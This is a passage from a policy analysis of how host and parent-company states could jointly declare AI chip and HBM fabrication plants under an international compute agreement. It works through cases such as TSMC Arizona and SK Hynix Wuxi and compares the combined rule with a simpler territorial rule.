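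5. If the host is outside the agreement or more than 60 days late, the parent state must file in full. Its figures enter the total, marked as the parent's, until the host's figures replace them.

The parent state would be the one that hosts the headquarters of the highest company in the plant's ownership chain whose main business is making chips. A filing by the parent state would not excuse a host state that also had a duty to file. Otherwise the host could leave the work, and the blame for any error, to the parent state.

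| Host state | Parent state | Who files in full | Short entry from parent | Can inspectors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party, files | Party | Host | Yes | Yes |
| Party, files | Not a party | Host | No | Yes |
| Party, doesn't file | Party | Parent, for the time being | Already filed | They have the right, but the host may refuse |
| Party, doesn't file | Not a party | Nobody, and the host is in breach | No | They have the right, but the host may refuse |
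| Not a party | Party | Parent | Not needed | No |
| Not a party | Not a party | Nobody | No | No |

A rule that gives both states a duty covers every plant that either a territorial or an ownership-based rule would cover, but a second government confirms an entry only if the host and parent states have both joined the agreement. That would be the case for six of the ten plants if the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany joined, and for none if only the United States and China did.

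### Three plants under the rule

For TSMC Arizona, the United States would file the full declaration, and Taiwan's list would name the site and show that TSMC owned all of it. If the United States reported 20,000 wafer starts a month, the total would count them once. If Taiwan did not join the agreement, the total would be the same, but nobody would confirm the ownership.

Taiwan's entry would not reveal a false US figure, since it contains no output. If the United States reported 20,000 wafers and the plant had started 25,000, the short list would still look correct. To catch this, the international body would need the right to ask Taiwan for the head office's production record for a particular quarter. The European protocol offers a precedent, since it lets the IAEA ask a state or Euratom to amplify or clarify anything either has reported. A similar clause would give inspectors a way to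 obtain the records in Hsinchu, which a purely territorial rule would not.

Micron's plants in Taiwan show how the fallback would work. If Taiwan took part in the agreement, its authorities would file a full declaration and the United States would list the plants. If Taiwan did not take part, the United States would file the full declaration and could order Micron's headquarters in Idaho to supply the figures. The data would probably be good, but no inspector could visit Taichung to check it.

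Taiwan might join later, and the two governments would then have to use the same definitions. A memory site might start 100,000 wafers a month, 30,000 of them for HBM. If the United States had been reporting only the HBM wafers and Taiwan began by reporting the whole site, declared capacity would rise by 70,000 wafers a month even though no machines had been added. The permanent identifier would show that both figures referred to one site, but it wouldn't explain the increase, so the form would need separate lines for total and HBM wafers.

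The agreement would apply to SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi only if it covers ordinary memory. China would then file in full and South Korea would list the plant, which would be easy because its address and ownership are well known. If China stopped filing, it would probably also stop the plant from sending output data to Korea, just when South Korea needed the data to file in China's place. South Korea should then file whatever SK Hynix's head office held, give the date of the latest figures, and explain what was missing. The chemical rule on plants at foreign bases already calls for such an explanation when a host can't arrange a full declaration.

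### Burden, secrecy and unverified figures

The extra paperwork for the ten plants would be small. South Korea would list five plants, Taiwan three and the United States two, and most entries would stay the same from year to year. Staying ready would be a heavier burden, because each parent state would need a law and an office that could produce full declarations at short notice. Japan set up a special office in April 1999, two years after the chemical convention entered into force, to deal with the weapons it had left in China, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Abandoned Chemical Weapons Office*. That office's work is far larger than compiling a list, but it shows that a state needs permanent staff at home to carry out a duty abroad. A single form for host and parent states would spare companies from preparing the same figures in two formats.

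Secrecy laws would seldom block disclosure of the short list, because most of the information on it is already in company accounts or press releases. They could still block the fallback when the host state is outside the agreement, because an agreement among other states cannot change the host's data law.

Relying on figures from a parent state with no access to the plant is also risky under a cap. Suppose the limit is 1 million accelerators a year. Hosts declare 900,000, and a parent state reports another 80,000 from a packaging plant in a non-party. The total of 980,000 appears to be within the limit. But if the parent's figure covers only 70 per cent of that plant's output, the real total is about 1,014,000. The international body should therefore publish the host and parent figures separately and leave some margin below the cap.

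Leaving out the parent's uncertain figure of 80,000 would be worse, because the plant's output would then count as zero in the total, which everyone knows is false.

### Whether mismatches would become accusations

Governments could use any difference between two filings politically. The Chinese and Japanese governments' lists barely differed, but *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* reports that more than a dozen countries publicly supported China's demand for faster work by Japan. An unexplained gap between U.S. and Chinese figures for chip output would attract at least as much attention.

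Omitting output from the parent's list removes most of the opportunities for the two filings to disagree. They could still differ on whether a plant existed, who controlled it or when it changed hands, but not on how many wafers it made. This is a large advantage over two full declarations, because reports of chemical trade often fail to match.

Governments need a chance to explain any remaining differences privately first. Under the European protocol, the IAEA can't draw conclusions about an inconsistency until it has given the state, and where appropriate Euratom, a chance to explain it. The OECD similarly tells tax offices to use country-by-country reports to choose which companies to examine, not as proof that a company owes more tax. An AI agreement could give both governments 60 days to explain a mismatch before other parties heard of it. A government that wanted a quarrel could still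 leak the letter about the mismatch, but it would have weaker grounds for accusing the other side.

### The simpler alternative

If all the important producers joined, a territorial rule would do nearly everything the combined rule does. If South Korea and the five states that host the ten plants took part, host declarations would cover all ten plants and most of the world's production of AI processors and HBM. The host's form could also name each plant's owner, as the chemical weapons form does, so the international body wouldn't need a second list just to identify the owners.

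The parent state's list might still reveal something the host had hidden, most plausibly a new packaging line. But the parent state would learn of the line only if the company reported it, and a company that had helped the host hide it would probably not report it at home either.

Access to head office's records is a more substantial advantage, but an agreement could provide it without the short list. It could combine the territorial rule with a requirement that each party obtain production records from companies based in its territory when the international body asks for them. Taiwan would then make no routine filings about TSMC's Phoenix plant, but it would have to produce TSMC's records if inspectors doubted the US declaration.

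The full combined rule is therefore worth its complexity mainly when an important host state stays out of the agreement. Even then, it can't cover plants whose host and parent states are both outside the agreement, such as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan if Taiwan stayed out. Finding a form of participation that Taipei and Beijing could both accept would add far more capacity to the count than any clause on foreign ownership.

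Drafters could begin with territorial declarations and the duty to supply head-office records, and require a full filing from the parent company's state only for plants in states that haven't joined. South Korea would have nothing to file about SK Hynix's Wuxi plant while China was a party and declared it. If China withdrew, South Korea would have a fixed period to send what the company's head office knew, and the site would keep its identifier.
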